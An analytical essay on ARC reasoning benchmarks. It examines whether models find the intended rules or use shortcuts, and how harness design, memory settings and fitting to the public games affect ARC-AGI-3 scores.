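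The generators can introduce shortcuts of their own. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which uses ARC-TGI, warns that a generator's tasks must not be solvable by a rule the generator's author didn't intend. It also reports how many generators' tasks a model can solve, because a model can get a high average by repeatedly solving tasks from a few easy generators.

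Tasks with new rules are a stronger test, but a lower score on them may only mean that they are harder. On P-ARC, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid 64% of the time, compared with 88% on the public training tasks of version 1. Beger and colleagues estimate that P-ARC's difficulty lies between that of versions 1 and 2, on which the model's semi-private scores are 94.0% and 69.2%, so 64% is lower than their estimate would suggest. But the model had only one attempt per task and a low effort setting, and the difficulty estimate comes from the team that designed P-ARC, not from a formal study with human volunteers.

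## Whether solvers find the intended rule

A model's failure on an altered task doesn't show which rule it used on the original, so researchers have also tested models on many more inputs per task, asked them to state their rules and examined their internal computations. Models often find the rule the designer intended, but less often than their scores suggest.

### What models give as their rules

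The main study of stated rules uses ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style tasks that Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023. It has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each task has three test inputs, which makes 480 test inputs in all. Each task focuses on one simple concept, so it is fairly clear what the designers wanted the solver to notice.

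Beger and colleagues gave the tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked them to state a rule in words along with each output grid. The team read the rules and sorted them into three classes. An intended rule uses the designers' concept, an unintended rule fits the demonstrations in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. For comparison, the team also classified rules that people had written for the same tasks in the 2023 study.

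In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the code numbers of their colours, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations, but Gemini's output grid was wrong. In an invented example of how this can happen, a demonstration has four shapes of equal size, which from top to bottom are blue (1), green (3), yellow (4) and red (2). The rule removes colours 1 and 2, which are the top and bottom shapes. If the order in the test grid is yellow, blue, red, green, the rule still removes blue and red, but these are now the middle two.

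A strange rule can also give the right answer. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a line. Claude took the numbers that occurred least often and returned the second smallest of them, which happened to be correct.

The table gives the results at medium reasoning effort. The models read the grids as digits and could run Python code, while people saw pictures. The last four columns are shares of the correct grids.

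| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because 19% of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. It would be 9% if those rules were like the rest, and 26%, almost the same as o3's, if none of them was intended. The higher figure is unlikely, since many people who solve a puzzle but describe its rule badly have presumably understood it. The difference is probably real, but its size is not well established.

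Classifying rules also takes judgement. When four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of members agreed on about 85% of them on average.

The models' rules also varied from run to run. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test inputs, and each model's rules fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of the inputs. The overall share of rules in each class hardly changed between runs. So a model may find the intended concept on one attempt and a shortcut on the next. Across all the models' attempts with digits, at least one of the three models stated the intended rule for 95% of the test inputs, and at least one person did so for 99%.

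### Does an unintended rule matter?

Beger and colleagues do not count unintended rules as mistakes, and some of these rules work well. In one task, shapes overlap in a stack and the solver must identify the bottom one. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. The upper shapes hide parts of the bottom one, so this rule works on the demonstrations and on all three test inputs. It would fail if a thin, hollow frame lay on top of a nearly solid block.

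The published percentages show how often each class of rule led to a correct grid. o3 produced correct grids for 75.6% of test inputs, and 72.7% of those grids came with an intended rule, so 55.0% of all test inputs had both. Another 2.3% had an intended rule but a wrong grid, so intended rules led to a correct grid 55.0 ÷ 57.3 = 96% of the time.

| | Correct after an intended rule | Correct after an unintended rule |
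|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

The comparison favours intended rules, because the answer key follows them. Harder tasks may also produce more unintended rules and more errors. Even so, nearly half of o3's unintended rules gave the wrong answer on the first new input, although they had fitted the demonstrations. Ordinary ARC scoring already penalises those rules, so only the unintended rules that happen to give the right answer inflate a score.

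If only correct grids accompanied by the intended rule counted, o3's score would fall from 75.6% to 55%. People's score would fall from 73% to about two thirds if the unclassified rules were intended as often as the classified ones, or to 54% if none of them was intended. So o3 scores slightly higher than people when only the grid has to be correct, but probably lower when the rule also has to be the intended one.

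A model may also state a rule it didn't use. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the stated rule. When the grids were given as digits, it did for 98% of o3's solutions and at least 92% of the other models'. But a model could have drawn the grid first and then written a rule to match. Wrong grids are better evidence that a model missed the intended rule. If Gemini had worked out that it should remove the top and bottom objects, it would probably have drawn the right grid. On about 13% of the test inputs, o3 gave both an unintended rule and a wrong grid, and most of those cases are hard to explain as good reasoning badly described.

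### Pictures instead of digits

The models did far worse when they received the tasks as pictures, but their grids worsened more than their rules did. These results are also from runs at medium effort with Python.

| | Correct grids from pictures | Intended rules from pictures |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With digits, o3 gave more correct grids (76%) than intended rules (57%). With pictures, it gave fewer correct grids than intended rules. Visual errors seem to be the main reason. Beger and colleagues found them in 49% of o3's picture solutions and 77% of Gemini's, including wrong grid sizes, objects slightly out of place and confused colours. A score from pictures therefore understates how often a model has understood the rule, while a score from digits overstates it. However, o3 found fewer intended rules with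 pictures than with digits.

One objection to the human comparison is that people saw coloured shapes, and might have used numerical shortcuts too if they had received arrays of digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but reply that the claims about humanlike reasoning rest on scores from the digit format. That justifies criticising those claims, but it doesn't show that people would think more abstractly than models given the same input.

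The study's percentages give a partial answer. The table, calculated from them, shows what share of o3's rules were unintended, counting only rules that fitted the demonstrations.

| o3 at medium effort | Digits | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Without Python | 34% | 16% |
| With Python | 33% | 32% |

Without Python, o3's share of unintended rules halved when pictures replaced digits. With Python, o3 can turn a picture back into an array of numbers, and the share was about the same for pictures as for digits. This suggests that many of the shortcuts come from using digits, which would fit GPT-5.2's lower scores when symbols replaced digits. But without Python, o3 found a rule that fitted the demonstrations for only 36% of the pictures, compared with 83% of the digit versions. The pictures it solved this way were probably the easier ones, which may lead to fewer shortcuts. Even a 16% share of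 unintended rules is well above the 4% for people, though the human figure covers only correct answers.

### Ten test inputs for each task

ConceptARC has only three test inputs per task, and it has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it. Mondorf and colleagues addressed both problems with ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new tasks, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs.

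A program builds each task from three parts: a layout of objects, a selector that picks which ones change, and an action that changes them. For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with small red markers around and inside it. If the selector picks the markers inside and the action recolours them green, the task tests the concept "inside and outside". Reviewers found that 6.2% of the first batch of tasks were inconsistent or ambiguous. After corrections, 99.75% of the tasks passed a second check.

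Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, did best, with 63.5% of the test inputs correct. The share of tasks it would solve completely depends on how its errors are spread across tasks. If each answer independently had a 63.5% chance of being correct, it would get all ten inputs right on about 1% of tasks (0.635¹⁰). If it either found a task's rule and got all ten inputs right, or missed the rule and got none right, it would solve 63.5% of tasks.

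| | At least one input right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Nearly 100% | 1% |
| Rule fully grasped or missed | 63% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93% | 23% |

On 70% of the tasks, Qwen got some answers right and others wrong. Impossible tasks are not the main cause of these mixed results, because on 69% of the tasks every input had a correct answer from at least one of the tested language models.

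The 23% figure probably understates how many rules Qwen found, because a model can find the right rule and still make a mistake in a grid. If Qwen applied correct rules successfully 96% of the time, as o3 did with intended rules on ConceptARC, it would get all ten inputs right on about 66% (0.96¹⁰) of the tasks whose rule it had found. It would then have found the rule on about 35% (0.23/0.66) of all the tasks.

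Mondorf and colleagues also asked for each answer in a separate response, so Qwen had to work out the rule ten times. A person who had found the rule would keep it for the remaining inputs. The mixed results may mean Qwen finds the rule on some attempts and misses it on others, which would match how much the stated rules varied between runs. Asking for all ten outputs in one response would help show whether Qwen is unreliable at finding the rule or at applying it.

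A small network called VARC, which treats the grids as images, behaved quite differently once it had enough examples. Like Vakde's transformer, VARC learns one embedding per task, so it doesn't start again for each test input. Trained from scratch on three demonstrations per task, it got 18% of the test inputs right, and solved all ten inputs on only 2% of tasks. With 24 demonstrations, it got 77% of the inputs right and solved all ten on 58% of tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved all ten on only 8% of tasks, so VARC had apparently learned most rules either well or badly. Three examples seem to be too few for this network to rule out partial rules and shortcuts, but a solver that needs 24 isn't learning from a few examples, which is what ARC is meant to test.

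Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.7% on the original ConceptARC, 23 points more than on the new tasks. Mondorf and colleagues judge the new tasks to be no harder and suspect that some models had trained on the originals. But the two sets also differ in design. The new counting tasks show the count as stripes drawn over the input grid, while the old ones typically used a separate bar, and Qwen's accuracy on counting tasks fell from 91% on the old set to 33% on the new one. The reviewers who checked the new tasks could see the answers, so their verdicts don't show how well people would do without them.

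### What the networks represent internally

If a model has formed an abstraction such as recolouring, it should represent two recolouring tasks similarly even when their grids look different. Mondorf and colleagues tested this by recording the numbers that Qwen3.5-27B computes at each layer after reading the third demonstration. They compared a reference task with two others, one with the same action and one with a different action, and measured how often the numbers for the same-action task were closer to those for the reference, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

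The early layers mainly grouped tasks by layout. Later layers grouped them by action. At the layer where this grouping was strongest, the second task was closer 73% of the time. The same comparison gave 65% for the concept, 63% for the layout and 58% for the selector.

Tasks with the same action might look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tasks with the same type of layout and similar sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. The figure for actions fell only to 72%. Visual features alone, without the model, reached 60%.

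This is evidence of real abstraction, because Qwen's internal state reflects the kind of change across tasks with different rules, and stored answer grids would not produce that pattern. But a solver also has to identify which objects to change, and Qwen's representations reflected this least. A model could detect that a task involves recolouring and still recolour the wrong objects. The evidence is also correlational, as Mondorf and colleagues point out, because they did not alter Qwen's internal state to see whether its answers changed.

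In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) examined whether VARC's embedding stores the rule. VARC normally uses test-time training to adjust both the embedding and the rest of the network, and it solves 54% of version 1's public evaluation tasks in two attempts. When Deliège and colleagues fixed the embedding at random values or zeros, the score barely fell. The network could therefore solve tasks without relying on the part that was supposed to hold the rule.

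They then let training change only the embedding. VARC solved just 17% of the tasks this way, but the embeddings became much more meaningful. When the researchers gave VARC copies of its training tasks, the original task's embedding was among the five closest to the copy's 86% of the time, compared with 6.5% under the usual method. On a set of artificial tasks with 15 possible rules, a simple classifier identified the rule every time from embeddings trained this way.

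These embeddings had limits. In another artificial set, each task moved a small object by a fixed number of cells. VARC could handle new moves between those it had trained on, but not moves beyond them. It had learned to move objects one cell and three cells to the right, yet Deliège and colleagues found no way to combine these into a move of four. Someone who understood how to move an object any number of cells would find this easy. But VARC has only 18 million parameters, so a large language model may not have the same limits.

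The embeddings also turned up an exact duplicate between version 1's training and public evaluation sets, so at least one task is not unique.

### The mistakes people make

The 2023 study did not collect rules for people's wrong answers, which makes people look more careful than they are. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues reconstructed such rules from the wrong grids in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026). They started with a correct program for each version 1 task, had a language model propose small edits, and kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong grid exactly. This worked for about half of the wrong answers they analysed from a study of more than 1,700 people, and about as often for Qwen3.5-27B's wrong answers.

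In one task, the solver has to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer matched a program that picked the rightmost shape. That rule fits the first two demonstrations but not the third, so the people who gave this answer probably settled on the rule without checking it against every demonstration.

| | People | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on one attempt | 59.9% | 80.6% |
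| Reconstructed errors whose rule fits some demonstrations | 20.9% | 40.0% |
| Reconstructed errors whose rule fits all demonstrations | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Reconstructed errors based on the wrong feature | 45.2% | 63.7% |

The two columns cover different selections of tasks, so small differences between them mean little. People and models made similar kinds of mistakes, and both tended towards rules simpler than the correct one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B produced simpler wrong rules when it did less reasoning. A classifier given only features of the reconstructed programs could barely distinguish Qwen's errors from people's, with an AUC of about 0.6. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) also reports that human errors on such puzzles often come from plausible hypotheses about the rule.

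People therefore use shortcuts too. But LeGris and colleagues studied wrong answers, so their results don't contradict the finding that o3's correct answers relied on unintended rules more often than people's did. How hard people find a task is also a poor guide to whether a model will fail it. The correlation between people's and models' success rates on individual tasks was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models.

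Beger and colleagues found that 52% of o3's wrong answers came from a rule that fits all the demonstrations, while LeGris and colleagues found 7% for Qwen. The studies used different models, tasks and methods. LeGris and colleagues could find only rules within a few edits of a correct program, and Gemini's rule of sorting by size and colour code might well be too far away. They left about half of the errors unexplained. Beger and colleagues relied on human readers, who may have accepted vaguely worded rules that would fail if run as programs. The true share for either model could be far from the published figure.

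### Newer models

The three models in the study of stated rules date from 2025. *PotARCin* tests newer models and checks their grasp of a rule without relying on a description in words. Beger and colleagues used the 400 public training tasks of version 1. For each task, they asked each model to write a program for the rule, judge whether five examples followed it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The table includes two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5.

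| | Correct grid | Passed all five tests | Expected if the five results were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 8% |

Scores drop partly because a model has to pass all five tests and can fail on any of them. All the models passed all five more often than they would have if their results on each test were independent, which is expected if some tasks are easier than others. The ranking also changed. Kimi gave fewer correct grids than MiniMax but passed all five tests nearly twice as often.

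The results are more informative for tasks where the model had written a program that passed all the published examples, since it must have found a workable rule. On those tasks, GPT-5.4 misjudged only 3% of the examples, but it failed to invent a valid new example 18% of the time and failed to work backwards 13% of the time.

Such failures may come from finding the rule unreliably, as with ConceptARC-100, and not from an inability to use a rule the model has found. Beger and colleagues put each question to the model in a fresh conversation without its own program, so it had to find the rule again. They nevertheless describe the failures as the model contradicting a rule it had correctly written down.

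On P-ARC's new and harder tasks, the five models, mostly running at low reasoning effort, passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time.

None of these newer studies prompts today's leading models to state their rules. The models' scores still roughly limit how many shortcuts they can be using, because shortcuts often fail. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on version 2. If its unintended rules failed 45% of the time, as o3's did on ConceptARC, and caused all its errors, it would have used them on about 4.2 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 9% of the tasks. But ARC Prize allows two attempts, and if the second had an independent chance of succeeding where the first failed, the figure could be as high as 21%. It could be higher still if a stronger model is better at finding shortcuts that work.

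## The interactive version: how the software around a model changes its score

In the first two versions of ARC, a solver gets all the evidence about a rule at once. In version 3, it has to gather the evidence by playing a small game, so it has to remember what it has tried. How much a language model remembers depends partly on its harness, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. The same model can score nearly 48 points higher with one harness than with another.

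### Games without stated rules or goals

In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. At each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and the game responds with a new grid. Nothing happens between turns, so there is no penalty for playing slowly. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what counts as winning.

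Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules the player has learned in earlier ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that outside knowledge would help as little as possible.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two finished every level. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100%, but as with version 2, this isn't the average person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

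### Scoring by the number of moves

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of moves a player needs with the number people needed. For each level, let *a* be the player's number of moves and *h* the human baseline, which is the number used by the median person among those who finished the level. The level score is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

A player who takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, one who takes ten times as many gets 1%, and one who doesn't finish the level gets zero.

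The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2 and so on. A game's score can't exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

In a game with five levels whose weights add up to 15, a model that finishes every level but always needs twice as many moves as people scores 25%. A model that matches people on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. So a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model failed to understand the games.

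ARC Prize stops a model that uses more than five times the human number of moves on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because finishing the level that slowly would earn less than 4%. However, a player has to finish each level to reach the next, so a model that was slow to understand a game would also lose its chance at the later levels, which carry more weight.

The score counts only moves made in the game. A model can reason, run code or rehearse a plan in its own simulation of the game without adding to the count, and many harnesses make use of this.

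### How the hidden games differ from the public ones

ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games. After seeing how practice on public tasks affected versions 1 and 2, it designed the hidden games so that their mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones. The designers also tested games for similarity, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

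All the games still share a format, a set of controls and a few basic concepts, so ARC Prize worries about two kinds of overfitting. A developer can fit a system to the public games or to this type of game, for example by training on thousands of imitations. To show how easily a system can overfit to the public games without understanding them, ARC Prize released a program that replays recorded human games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the program scores 100% on the public games, while the community leaderboard lists 95.3%.

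ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses using only three public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University let the model run Python code on a record of its past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses are not a useful way to measure progress, because success on games their designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

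These two results don't fully support that conclusion. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the Duke harness apparently carried over to one new game. It did not carry over to BP35, but that game may have been too hard for Opus 4.6 with any harness. The basic idea is also still in use. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who worked on the Duke harness, and her co-authors won the 2026 contest's paper track with a method that lets a model use code to search its complete game history.

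### The two settings that tripled Sol's score

At launch in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on the hidden games. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8%. OpenAI was puzzled that the score was still so low for a model that could finish the video game Pokémon FireRed, and its researchers traced much of the problem to ARC Prize's harness.

The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, Sol could see at most about 42 grids, while a single level can take a person about 50 moves.

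OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each setting helped.

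The Decoder presented the 38.3% as beating Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is unsound because OpenAI measured its figure on the public games, while the 30.2% appears to come from the hidden ones. The article also reports that Chollet accepted the use of general settings that OpenAI offered to all its customers and had not developed for ARC. He acknowledged that using different settings makes models harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

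OpenAI's finding also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model correctly noticed a mirror effect in one game but did not commit to it, and went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize attributed this to difficulty compressing observations into a theory, but a model that loses its reasoning after every move could easily look indecisive. The harness can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 4.7 had the opposite problem and settled confidently on wrong theories.

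### Why Sol did better on the public games

With ARC Prize's harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, although ARC Prize describes the public games as harder in its current testing policy.

The gap of 5.5 points could be due to chance. Each of the 25 public games is worth 4 points of the public score, so the gap is less than a game and a half. If Sol got either a perfect score or nothing on each game, the standard error of the gap would be about 7.7 points. Partial scores would make it smaller, but probably not small enough to make the gap convincing.

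Sol may also have scored higher because its training data included discussions of three of the public games, which had been available since a preview in the summer of 2025. Together these games are worth up to 12 points of the public score, more than twice the gap. ARC Prize publishes replays of each game a model plays, so one could test this explanation by recalculating the average without those three games.

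A third possibility is that which set is harder depends on how strong the player is. The public games may have easier early levels and harder late levels than the hidden ones. A weak model that rarely gets past the early levels would then score better on the public games, while a strong model that reaches the end would score better on the hidden ones. This would reconcile the testing policy with *ARC-AGI-3*, which called the public games easier, but it is only a guess. Scores for individual levels would show whether it is right.

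### Near-perfect scores on the public games

By the end of July 2026, several harnesses had scored about 99% or more on the public games, according to their developers, while the verified record on the hidden games was 30.2%. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists Tycho at 100%, Retrodict at 99.9%, baseline1 at 99.0% and NOOA, an Nvidia harness, at 85.1%.

Many of the best harnesses have the model write a program that simulates the game. The model checks the program against the moves it has already made, corrects it where its predictions were wrong, and then plans inside the simulation before making another real move. This suits the scoring rule well because simulated moves don't count against the score.

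Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness of this kind, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema scored 99% with two Claude models and 95.35% with Sol. Sol scored 13.3% on the same games with ARC Prize's harness, so Schema raised its score by 82 points without changing the model.

Part of that gain comes from second attempts. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran the game again with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score. They did not count the moves in the discarded attempt, although the benchmark is supposed to measure how efficiently a player learns a game it has not played before. But second attempts can't explain most of the gain. If each attempt independently had a 78% chance of a perfect score and otherwise scored zero, single attempts would average 78% and the better of two would average about 95%.

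A more serious problem is that anyone can study the public games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announces the release of 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing them. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, describes an obvious case of fitting to these games. GPT-5.6 scored 100% and wrote manuals for the games, and a weaker model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, learned from those manuals and scored 96.42%. Bedi openly presents this as a demonstration that agents can learn from one another, but Gemini's score doesn't measure how it would handle a game without a manual.

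### Telling general aids from fitting

A tester can find out what kind of help a harness provides by running the same model with and without it on the public games, the hidden games and games unrelated to ARC.

| What the harness provides | Public games | Hidden games | Unrelated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the public games | Large gain | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| Strategies for ARC-style games | Large gain | Large gain | Little or no gain |
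| A general aid, such as better memory | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain |

Comparing how much the software raises scores on public and hidden games shows whether it was fitted to the public ones. Finding out whether it helps in general or only supplies strategies for ARC-style games requires testing it on unrelated games too. The model must stay the same throughout, and the unrelated games should also require the player to discover rules over many moves, because memory doesn't help in a game that lasts only three moves.

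For Schema, Tycho and the other harnesses with near-perfect scores, only the gain on public games is known. Writing and testing a simulation sounds like a general method, but their developers could also have adjusted the details until the harnesses did well on those games.

Contest entries provide some evidence from hidden games. The leading entry in June 2026, by Tufa Labs, used an open model with 27 billion parameters that played by writing and running Python code, much as in the Duke harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, the team kept its harness simple and found that hand-crafted tools made the model perform worse. The third-place developer reported that results on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly.

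Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the 2026 contest on version 3 with 72.56%. Fitting to the public games is unlikely to explain such a high score on hidden games with different mechanics, but strategies for ARC-style games might explain it.

Some harnesses were not originally built for ARC. *Continual Harness* describes one that Karten and his colleagues first tested on Pokémon games. It lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and improve its own instructions, and it scored 20.5% on ARC's public games. OpenClaw, another such harness, scored 5.2% after ARC Prize adapted it. Both scores are far below those of the best harnesses on the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that much of the leaders' advantage is specific to ARC, because the entries date from different months and probably used different models.

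### The standard harness and the provider adapter

ARC Prize now reports two kinds of score on the hidden games. One comes from its standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other comes from the provider adapter, which uses the model provider's own features for managing long conversations, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

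In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways, at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

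The gap of 36 points or more on the same 55 games is too large to be chance, and it can't come from fitting to the public games because these games are hidden. Together with Sol's gain on the public games, it is good evidence that the two settings help with ARC games generally. The settings probably help outside ARC too, since OpenAI developed them for its ordinary products, but neither experiment included unrelated games.

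More reasoning effort raised the score considerably with the standard harness but made no clear difference with the adapter. A likely reason is that a model without a good memory has to work out the game repeatedly, and more reasoning helps it do so more accurately each time.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting left little private reasoning to retain, most of the benefit must have come from a better record of the game so far. Running the adapter with one feature enabled at a time would settle the question.

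Constantin's title is an overstatement. She rightly objects to comparisons between Astra's 99.9% with the adapter and Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. But with the standard harness and maximum effort, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol. The harness accounts for the other 37 points of the difference. Astra also did, unprompted, what a model is instructed to do in harnesses like Schema. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them.

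In November, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first to score 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports. Faisal gives the scores for both harnesses.

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points, but this lead is uncertain because the test had only 55 games. The standard error of the difference could be as large as 8 points, though it is probably smaller because both models played the same games.

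The standard harness is also not entirely neutral, because giving every model the same interface is a greater handicap for a model trained to rely on its past reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 may be better at learning new games, or only better at writing useful notes to itself. The provider adapter better shows what a model can do in use, and its scores are fairer to compare with those of people, who don't forget their plans after every move. But outsiders can't inspect the reasoning a company's servers retain, and scores of 97.5% and 100% barely distinguish the models.

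### Do ARC scores track other abilities?

The standard scores agree with at least one broad measure, the Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks of science, knowledge and other skills. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and GPT-6 Astra about five points further back. The three models rank in the same order on version 3 with the standard harness, but two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six. A meaningful correlation would require many more models, all tested with the same harness.

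The size of an improvement on ARC is a poor guide to improvement elsewhere. The standard score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The programmer Simon Willison lists OpenAI's results for the same two models on two cybersecurity benchmarks, where scores rose from 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench and from 30.3% to 42.4% on ExploitGym.

The scoring formula makes changes in performance on ARC look larger. A model that finished every level with 3.6 times as many moves as people would score 7.8%, while one that used 1.26 times as many would score 63%. Sol probably left many levels unfinished, so this example doesn't describe what actually changed, but it shows that a score eight times as high need not mean eight times the ability.

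High scores on version 3 also came in the same year as major results in mathematics. According to Faisal, ARC Prize argued that the AI proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis drew on the same abilities as its games: setting goals, planning, memory and exploration. The timing is weak evidence for this, because nearly every measure of AI ability rose in 2026, so any two would appear related.

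A high score does not guarantee competence at ordinary work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2, which leads version 3 with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which leads it with the provider adapter.

A low score doesn't rule out exceptional ability either. OpenAI reports that Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks. The conjecture states that if a network stays connected when any one link is removed, some collection of loops covers every link exactly twice. Sol scored 7.8% on games that untrained people usually finish or give up on within ten minutes.

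The harness explains part of the contrast. With its memory intact, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, not far below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. A proof is also a single best result, however many attempts failed before it, whereas the ARC score is an average over 55 games in which every wasted move counts against the model. Models can learn mathematics from a vast literature, while ARC's designers tried to ensure that nothing a model had read would help.
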